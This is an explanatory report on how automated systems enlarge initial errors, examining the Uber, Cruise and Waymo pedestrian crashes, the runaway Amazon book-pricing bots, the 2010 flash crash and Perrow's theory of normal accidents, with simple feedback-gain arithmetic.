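# When Automated Systems Make Errors Worse: Self-Driving Crashes, Runaway Pricing Bots and Flash Crashes

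## How an automated system can make an error larger

Many automated systems, including those that drive taxis, set prices in online shops and trade on exchanges, act without waiting for a person to approve each step. When one of them acts on a mistake, its own or somebody else's, the next step can make the damage worse. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) recounts how a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path in October 2023. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how two booksellers' programs raised each other's prices until an out-of-print book reached that price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studies the events of May 6, 2010, when a program sold stock index futures for a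 mutual fund company without regard to price, in a market that plunged and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes.

The taxi relied partly on machine learning, but the pricing and selling programs followed short fixed rules, so an error can grow without sophisticated AI.

Amplification here means the growth of an initial error because of what an automated system does next. The initial error can come from anywhere; in San Francisco, a human driver started the chain of events. Amplification includes only the harm that would not have occurred if the system had done nothing further. If the taxi had stayed where it first stopped, the pedestrian would still have had the injuries from the two impacts, so only the dragging counts. If software makes a bad decision and the harm ends there, the error has not been amplified, even if the decision was disastrous.

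### Four ways an error grows

A system can misclassify its situation and then do something that would have been sensible if the classification had been right. The Cruise software classified the collision as a side impact, and pulling out of traffic is reasonable after a side impact. Pulling over was also a safety feature, and in cases like this the harmful action is often one that engineers added to reduce harm.

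Two systems can also form a feedback loop, in which the output of each becomes the input of the other. Neither system has to be broken. Each bookseller's program followed its rule, but their interaction produced the absurd price. A single system can also form a loop if it measures a quantity that its own actions affect.

A flaw in a self-driving car's software can also affect a whole fleet, because every vehicle may run the same code. Unlike a human driver's bad habit, which stays with that driver, the same mistake can happen in many places, though it becomes no more severe in any one car.

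Finally, an automated system can act before people have time to stop it. By Koopman's timeline, the Cruise taxi began to move again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and the remote staff connected when it was already pulling over. Speed takes away the chance to correct an error, which makes the other ways of enlarging one more dangerous, though it doesn't create errors by itself. One event can easily combine several of these ways, as the San Francisco crash did.

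### When a loop dies out and when it runs away

The simplest description of a feedback loop is one line of arithmetic:

e(t+1) = g × e(t)

Here e(t) is the size of the error after t rounds, and g, the gain, is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies it. After t rounds the original error has become g multiplied by itself t times, times the starting value. Suppose a price starts out wrong by $10:

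| Gain g | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $0.01 | $0.00 |
| 0.9 | $9.00 | $8.10 | $3.49 | $0.05 |
| 1.0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1.1 | $11.00 | $12.10 | $25.94 | $1,173.91 |

Below 1 the error fades, even if slowly. Above 1 it grows, and the growth looks harmless for the first few rounds. (A negative gain makes the error swing from too high to too low and back, like a driver who overcorrects at the wheel. The swings die out or grow depending on whether g, ignoring its sign, is below or above 1.)

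When two systems respond to each other in a loop, the gain is the product of their responses. One bookseller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. The product is about 1.268, enough to double the price roughly every three rounds. Eisen pointed out that any two factors whose product exceeds 1 will also make prices climb. The undercutting rule looks cautious by itself, and neither seller could have computed the gain from only one of the programs.

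The gain in a real feedback loop rarely stays constant. A person notices the error, a limit stops the process, or conditions change so that the same rule has a stronger effect than before, as can happen in markets.

### Terms from driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. In NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains fully responsible and must keep watching. A Level 4 system does all the driving within a limited service area and needs no human driver. NHTSA uses the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, but the cases here are at Level 4 unless the text states otherwise. With driver assistance (Level 2), the person behind the wheel can catch an error, but a driverless taxi may have nobody on board to do so.

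A driverless car may still get advice from a person elsewhere, which is called remote assistance. In a 2026 comment to the regulator, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asks that crash records separate this from remote operation, in which the distant person controls the car. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, has about 70 assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, too many to watch continuously. Waymo maintains that its cars can reject a suggestion, as Interaksyon reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven companies, doubts the industry's claim that cars ignore dangerous advice, and cites a federal investigation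 of a Waymo incident. None of the seven disclosed how often its assistants step in.

In US vehicle law, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. The remedy may be only a software update, so a recalled car need not visit a garage. The figure in the headline of Hawkins (2026), *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*, is presumably the number of cars recalled, since it is roughly the size of Waymo's whole fleet and 3,900 separate defects would be implausible.

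### Terms from markets

On most modern exchanges, buyers and sellers trade through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the best offer to buy is $1.50. A trader who wants to sell four lots at once sells two at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48. The sale uses up the better offers, so the next seller can get only $1.48. The price has fallen by two cents even though nobody has learned anything new about what the asset is worth.

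Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price far. Gould and colleagues say it is hard to define formally and use the economist Albert Kyle's description of a liquid market, in which a quick purchase and resale costs little, a large order moves the price only slightly, and the price recovers soon after a random shock. Market makers supply much of the liquidity by continually offering both to buy and to sell. They earn the gap between the two prices in return for the risk of holding what they have bought, but they can take on only a limited amount of that risk. In the theory that Kirilenko and colleagues set out to test, a sudden excess of sell orders can exceed that limit, and market makers then buy more only after the price has dropped far enough to compensate them for the extra risk.

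A market's gain, g, can change while every program in it stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trading programs together sell 40 more lots whenever the price falls by one cent. If the order book is deep enough that it takes 100 lots to push the price down a cent, those sales cause a further fall of 0.4 cents, so g is 0.4 and the decline peters out. If buyers withdraw until 20 lots can push the price down a cent, the same sales cause a further fall of two cents, so g is 2 and each fall causes another twice as large.

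### Perrow's normal accidents

The best-known general theory of such chains predates all three examples. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that adding warnings and safeguards to a complicated technology can create new kinds of accident. He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of a reactor core melted. According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four failures coincided there. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could have handled any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading indications, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

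Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to magnifying errors. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that there is no slack, processing cannot wait, and trouble spreads before anyone can isolate it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact simply, so people can at least understand its failures. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher falls ill, another can take the class. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow called accidents there "normal" because he considered them inevitable, even if rare.

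Perrow's checklist gives feedback loops as a sign of complexity and processes that can't be delayed as a sign of tight coupling, and the entry names global financial markets as a recent addition to the risky systems. Programs that react to one another at machine speed fit this description well, but a single defect repeated across a fleet is closer to what Perrow called a component failure accident, which is far more common and which people could have prevented.

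The theory also describes a dilemma for whoever has to step in. Tight coupling calls for fast decisions by central decision-makers who can see the whole system, but unexpected interactions call for judgment by the people closest to the problem. Perrow found no clear way to have both without a massive redesign.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and coupling raise risk but reject Perrow's fatalism. They object that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity and can backfire. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its connections. They don't have to foresee every cause of an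 accident to protect against it, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without a complete list of the ways it might sink.

The objection is sound about engineering but a little unfair to Perrow, whose entry does recommend redesigning some dangerous systems to be simpler and looser. Both sides cite air traffic control, which became safer as planners separated aircraft and routes. They still disagree about how much such changes sacrifice. Dulac and colleagues hold that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, whereas Perrow stresses that people build tightly coupled systems for their speed and economy. In automated trading, exchanges face this tradeoff with trading halts, which pause trading when a price moves beyond a set limit. A halt loosens the coupling but sacrifices some speed.

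### What each kind of evidence can establish

An investigation can establish how one event unfolded. With good logs, it can reconstruct the sequence to a fraction of a second and show which action followed from which reading. It is less reliable at identifying the cause. Perrow observes that if investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody examines the plants where A and B were present and nothing happened. Hindsight also distorts judgments of risk. US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a toxic release, and afterwards judged it an accident waiting to happen.

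Trading records ease the problem because they also cover ordinary days. Kirilenko and colleagues had the transactions of every account in the futures market for the day of the 2010 crash and the three days before it, so they could check whether traders had changed their behavior. Explanations that lack such records deserve less weight. *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025) attributes the crash to small data errors, but the passages that Kirilenko and colleagues quote from the US regulators' joint report start with the large selling program and mention no such errors.

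A crash count for a deployed system shows how often crashes happen only if it is divided by a measure of use, such as miles driven. Ten crashes in one million miles is a worse record than twenty in ten million. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must report crashes but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and the agency warns that its counts are not adjusted for either. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may also report more crashes because it learns of more. Counts also depend on what qualifies as a crash. For a study of Level 4 vehicles, IIHS excluded 25% of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remainder as less severe than what human drivers typically report to police, which left about one record in six. Mileage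 data can solve part of the problem. MITRE (2025) pooled figures for individual vehicles from several manufacturers and showed that comparing crash rates this way is feasible for driver assistance, though even a sound rate does not explain how the crashes happened.

Researchers can isolate a cause by running the same simulated market twice with one rule changed, but the result depends on what the simulation allows to happen. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) names two options in its subtitle, replaying a recorded market to a single trading program or letting many programs interact. In a plain replay, the recorded orders cannot respond to the new program, so a feedback loop between traders cannot form. An interactive simulation allows one, but its traders are invented, and Gould and colleagues found that many order book models poorly resemble real order books. Such experiments can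 prove that a mechanism is possible and show what triggers it, but they do not establish how often it occurs on a real exchange.

Even a long list of accidents cannot establish that frequency, because it omits the uneventful operation that belongs in the denominator and many of the events that belong in the numerator. Hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for a disaster like the one at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, but Perrow notes that there has been only one Bhopal. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic in other circumstances. A list of famous disasters leaves out both those releases and the plants that ran without incident. Which cases get onto such a list also depends on chance. Eisen learned of the runaway book price because a colleague went to buy a copy, and he thought it impossible that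 they had stumbled on the only case.

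## Investigations of self-driving car crashes

Three collisions between self-driving cars and pedestrians left unusually detailed records. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco, in October 2023, a Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her. In Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, a Waymo taxi braked hard but still hit a child, who had minor injuries. Investigators could use logs and camera footage to follow decisions that took fractions of a second, though much of that material came from the companies.

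### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates transport accidents to determine their probable cause and recommend improvements. It does not assign legal fault. The fullest account of the Tempe crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with a test version of an automated driving system. It drove itself along mapped routes, but an employee had to sit in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the night of March 18, it was travelling at close to the 45 mph speed limit when a 49-year-old woman began walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

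Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The NTSB calculated that the SUV needed only 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. But the software never identified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its classification of her. The readings below come from the log the NTSB examined. All but the first rely on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

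| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
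| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the goal assigned to that type of object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions. It could not calculate a speed from only one position, so it usually treated the woman as stationary after each change. If the next reading kept the same classification, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the SUV. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction placed her outside the SUV's path. The discarded positions would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road.

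A correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from their movement if it classified them as pedestrians continuously. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. The company trained operators for this, so such crossings were foreseeable.

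Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross mid-block. When the company simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software recognized the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. That version included several changes, so the simulation cannot isolate the effect of keeping past positions.

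The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The software did this whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, roughly three quarters of what the SUV could achieve, or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

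After the one-second delay, Uber's software would brake as hard as the company's limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe. Because the collision could no longer be avoided, the software sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

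The lost second probably mattered less than the seconds before it, when the software was still misjudging her path. Rough calculations from the recorded speeds suggest that the SUV covered about 73 feet in the last 1.2 seconds, and that it would have hit her at about 17 mph if it had braked at Uber's permitted maximum for that whole distance. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, which raises the estimate to about 35 mph.

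The SUV also had Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could both respond to pedestrians but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so it could leave Volvo's safeguards on.

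Volvo simulated the crash with those safeguards active, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The SUV missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got a similar outcome on a closed course, where the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

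With Volvo's braking off and Uber's own braking restricted, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down toward where she had put it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking early enough to avoid her.

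Uber had made such inattention more likely to go unnoticed. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that seldom fails.

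The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. The probable cause does not mention the software, but the NTSB faulted Uber in its findings for failing to manage the software's known limits. This fits the agency's view that a test system will contain errors, so the company has to provide other layers of protection.

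The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and then evaluate them. At the time, submission was voluntary and the assessments did not need approval. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application with a plan for handling crash risks and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two employees in each car and no action suppression.

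### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

After the San Francisco crash, Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with officials. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, with large parts of the Exponent report redacted.

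The taxi and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove through the intersection toward a pedestrian who was crossing on the far side against the signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and carried her on its hood and roof. She then fell into the taxi's lane, landing 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her.

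Up to that first collision, the taxi's software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly, and its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision. But it planned only around whether either of them would enter the taxi's path, and did not account for the Nissan throwing her there. In the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts, the taxi sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph. It began to brake and steer only a quarter of a second before it hit her, at 18.6 mph.

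Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. Human drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and would then have needed more than another second to stop, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. It added that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even by reacting to the first collision. This seems inconsistent with its own calculation, by which the taxi had about two seconds after the first collision to start braking. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), however, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argues that the taxi had several possible ways to avoid the first impact, and that its programming kept it from recognizing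 that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian.

The software's next steps are less disputed. After detecting a collision, it looked up the last known position of the object it had hit to determine which side of the car had made contact. The pedestrian was lying on the road, mostly hidden from the lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg bent toward the neighboring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

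The mistake differed from the one in Tempe, where changing labels had spoiled the prediction. Losing the label "pedestrian" made no difference here, because at this stage the Cruise software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable person. Its response depended on her position. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it selected a less urgent maneuver, which was to move to the outermost lane and stop there.

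The taxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped. If the software had detected this, the side-impact error might have done no further harm. But the digital map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the location and drove on. The taxi reached 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. As the taxi dragged her, its left rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the software interpreted the mismatch as a fault in the car. This triggered an immediate stop, and the taxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after it had first hit her.

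Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on. A computer could have followed a similar rule. In his *Lessons*, Koopman suggests that after the taxi hit a pedestrian, it should have waited for a remote worker's confirmation before moving. The taxi would have blocked a lane for a while, but it would not have dragged the pedestrian, even with the wrong impact location and the wrong map.

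#### What Cruise told officials

Cruise learned about the dragging in pieces. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved. According to Koopman's reading of the reports, the remote assistance staff seem to have known almost immediately. Meanwhile, executives were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the taxi for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Shortly after midnight, employees who did not yet know about the dragging drafted a press statement that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact. At 3:45 a.m., a senior engineer reported the taxi's second movement on an internal channel. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met with officials later that day.

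According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff played or tried to play a 45-second video at those meetings that included the dragging. They did not mention the dragging themselves, having decided to let the "video speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly and in full. NHTSA received a copy within hours. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not determine from computer records which video the department had seen. Reporters saw a shorter clip that ended just before the taxi hit the pedestrian, and Cruise did not correct its public account after it learned about the dragging.

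Cruise's leaders admitted that they had not explained the dragging in their first meetings with regulators. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead the regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward them. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but it did not interview any of the regulators who had accused Cruise of withholding facts. Its conclusion about intent therefore rests mainly on messages and recollections from Cruise's side.

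The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on October 24, 2023. Federal regulators opened an investigation, a recall followed, and the utilities commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions. Cruise later paid the pedestrian, who survived, a settlement of about $10 million, and California regulators fined the company for being less than truthful, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

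### Waymo in Santa Monica, January 2026

The Santa Monica investigation is unfinished, and the best neutral account so far is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, a Waymo taxi dropped off a passenger near an elementary school, then turned onto 24th Street and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. A 9-year-old got out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead. The taxi braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

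The taxi stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant in Michigan called emergency services and later gave the car directions for moving to the curb.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also maintains that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of a moving car grows with the square of its speed, so a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

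The 14 mph figure came from an older Waymo computer model, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). This is presumably the model that Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested on simulated traffic conflicts in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. It represents a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard, and the Waymo researchers acknowledge that nobody is so consistently attentive. In 16 simulated conflicts based on real fatal crashes, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented 10.

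In that respect the model is a demanding standard. But it leaves out part of what good drivers do, because the simulated human has the same speed and position as the Waymo car until the hazard appears. Scanlon and colleagues chose this design to isolate the emergency response. For Santa Monica, the resulting figure would apply to an attentive person who was already driving past the line of cars at 17 mph. It could not show whether such a person would have chosen that speed.

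The taxi might not have hit the child if it had been going slightly slower. If it slowed from 17 to 6 mph at a steady rate, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car going about 16 mph. The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but the collision happened only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. By this rough estimate, a driver who had kept to 15 mph and braked as quickly as the taxi would have stopped before reaching the child. A human driver would probably have braked later, and so might have needed to go even slower.

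In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman makes a similar objection without calculations, saying that a careful and competent driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. He adds in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that companies often call a crash physically unavoidable, which implies that they are not at fault, although a careful driver would have reacted to the risky setting before the emergency began. Waymo's claim and Koopman's objection can both be true, because the car may have approached the child faster than a careful driver would and then responded to her better than a person could.

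Waymo and the Delft University of Technology have since developed a new model of a careful, competent driver (Waymo, 2026). Its main improvement is that it can also reproduce how a human drives before a crash, which makes it better suited to addressing the disagreement over Santa Monica. The result will still depend on how cautious a driver Waymo assumes.

NHTSA opened its own inquiry five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) focuses on whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around it. Investigators also plan to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones and what the taxi did after the impact. NHTSA's opening notice says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, and it mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The NTSB,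 which has video from the car and a school security camera, describes cars waiting in a queue. Federal records show one earlier contact between a Waymo car and a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Both federal investigations were still open in June 2026, and the NTSB had not named a probable cause.

### Where the software added to the harm

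The Cruise crash is the clearest case of amplification because the taxi began dragging the pedestrian after it had stopped. This is true even if the first impact was unavoidable, and showing it doesn't require a model of how a human would have driven.

The Tempe crash is harder to judge because there was only one impact, and a car that "does nothing further" at 44 mph keeps rolling. Still, the first error, a wrong label on a woman 350 feet away, was harmless in itself. It became dangerous because the software discarded her past positions each time the label changed, and then withheld braking when it finally predicted a collision. The most useful comparison is with the same SUV before Uber modified it, and by that standard Uber's system made the outcome worse. Volvo's simulations and Thatcham's track test both suggest that the factory-equipped car would have avoided her or hit her much more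 slowly, even if the driver had been just as distracted.

In the Santa Monica crash, there is no sign so far that the software made the harm worse after the child appeared, and it may well have reduced it. Whether the trip as a whole was safer than with a careful human driver depends on the car's approach speed, which NHTSA is investigating.

Investigators could check some of this evidence independently. In Tempe, the NTSB compared Uber's speed data with Volvo's separate recorders, obtained the operator's streaming records through the police, and attended a night-time test of how far ahead a driver could see a pedestrian. But the sequence of labels and predictions came from Uber's own system. Exponent likewise relied on data from Cruise and stated that it could not guarantee the data were accurate or complete. The redactions in its report cover nearly all of the detailed analysis of how the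 software interpreted events after the impact, so outsiders cannot retrace how Exponent reached its published conclusions.

In the Santa Monica crash, the NTSB has confirmed the initial speed of 17 mph and the braking, but its preliminary account doesn't include an impact speed. Waymo supplied both the impact speed of under 6 mph and the estimate of 14 mph for a human driver. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser now at George Mason University, told Axios that the company should release its video, which would also show what the child was doing before she came out from behind the car.

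## Pricing bots that ran out of control

No agency routinely investigates wrong prices the way the NTSB investigates fatal crashes, so most of the evidence comes from customers, sellers and company statements. The fly book case is unusually well documented because the prices were public and Eisen recorded enough of them for anyone to recalculate the spiral.

### The book about flies

*The Making of a Fly* is a 1992 book on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. In April 2011, Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for more than a million dollars each. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were established businesses with thousands of customer ratings. Both evidently used repricing bots, programs that change a seller's prices automatically, often in response to rivals.

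Eisen watched the listings from April 8 to 18, according to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011). In a post dated April 22, Eisen describes a daily cycle in which profnath's bot slightly undercut bordeebook's price, and several hours later bordeebook's bot raised its own price again. Together, the two factors of 0.9983 and 1.270589 multiplied bordeebook's price by about 1.2684 each round.

Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price when the story began as $2,198,177.95. Repeatedly applying the two factors to that figure gives these results:

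| Rounds | Calculated price | Recorded price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting point) | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,788,233 | Nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten rounds, the calculated price is about $41 from the recorded peak, so the two rules explain the whole climb without a surge in demand or a human decision.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long the loop had been running. If each round multiplies a price by g, the number of rounds it takes to get from a price P₀ to a price P is:

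n = ln(P / P₀) / ln(g)

A starting price of $100 gives 12.376 / 0.2378, or about 52 rounds. At one round a day, the spiral would have begun in late February. The $100 is an assumption, but starting from $35 would add only about four rounds. On this estimate, the price passed $1,000 on the 10th day and $1 million on the 39th, and neither seller corrected it in the four weeks between.

Eisen could only guess why the sellers had chosen these rules. He supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Why bordeebook always charged 27% more was harder to explain. Eisen's preferred theory was that bordeebook did not have the book. It may have hoped that its better customer ratings would attract a buyer. It would then have to buy a copy from someone else, and the markup would cover the cost. Neither the booksellers nor Amazon answered CNN's questions.

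The price peaked on April 18. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again about 1.27059 times profnath's, so bordeebook's rule was still running. Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* noted that the price was back up to $237.19 by April 23. Two days later CNN found a new copy listed at $976.98. This second climb probably had some cause other than the new spiral Eisen suspected, because two daily rounds of the old rules would have raised $237.19 to only about $382, and The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* reported that profnath had dropped out of the contest.

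No one appears to have bought the book at these prices, so the sellers lost at most the chance to sell it at a normal price. Victor Rosenman, head of the repricing company Feedvisor, told CNN that a simple price ceiling would have prevented the episode and that he was surprised it had happened.

### When prices explode and when they collapse

The product of the two sellers' factors is the gain of the loop. Prices rise without limit if the gain is above 1 and fall toward zero if it is below 1. The outcome can be hard to guess from the individual rules. A 10% undercut and a 10% markup don't cancel out, because 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99, so the price falls by 1% a round. If the markup is 12%, the product is 1.008 and the price rises by 0.8% a round.

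Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would lower the price slightly each round, multiplying it by about 0.9966, and it would halve after about 204 rounds. At one round a day, that would take nearly seven months, which leaves plenty of time to notice. But Rosenman said that some bots change prices a few times an hour, and at three rounds an hour the price would halve in less than three days.

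A falling price is also more dangerous for the seller. Hardly anyone will buy a book for a million dollars, but people quickly buy goods that are far too cheap.

### Goods for a penny

RepricerExpress, a repricing service that advertised itself as "risk free", cut some sellers' prices on Amazon's UK site to as little as 1p between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday, December 12, 2014, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014).

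The cause was apparently a software error, not a price loop. London Loves Business attributes the fault to a mistake at the Derry-based company. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* explains that the software was supposed to keep prices at or above each seller's minimum but somehow ignored this limit.

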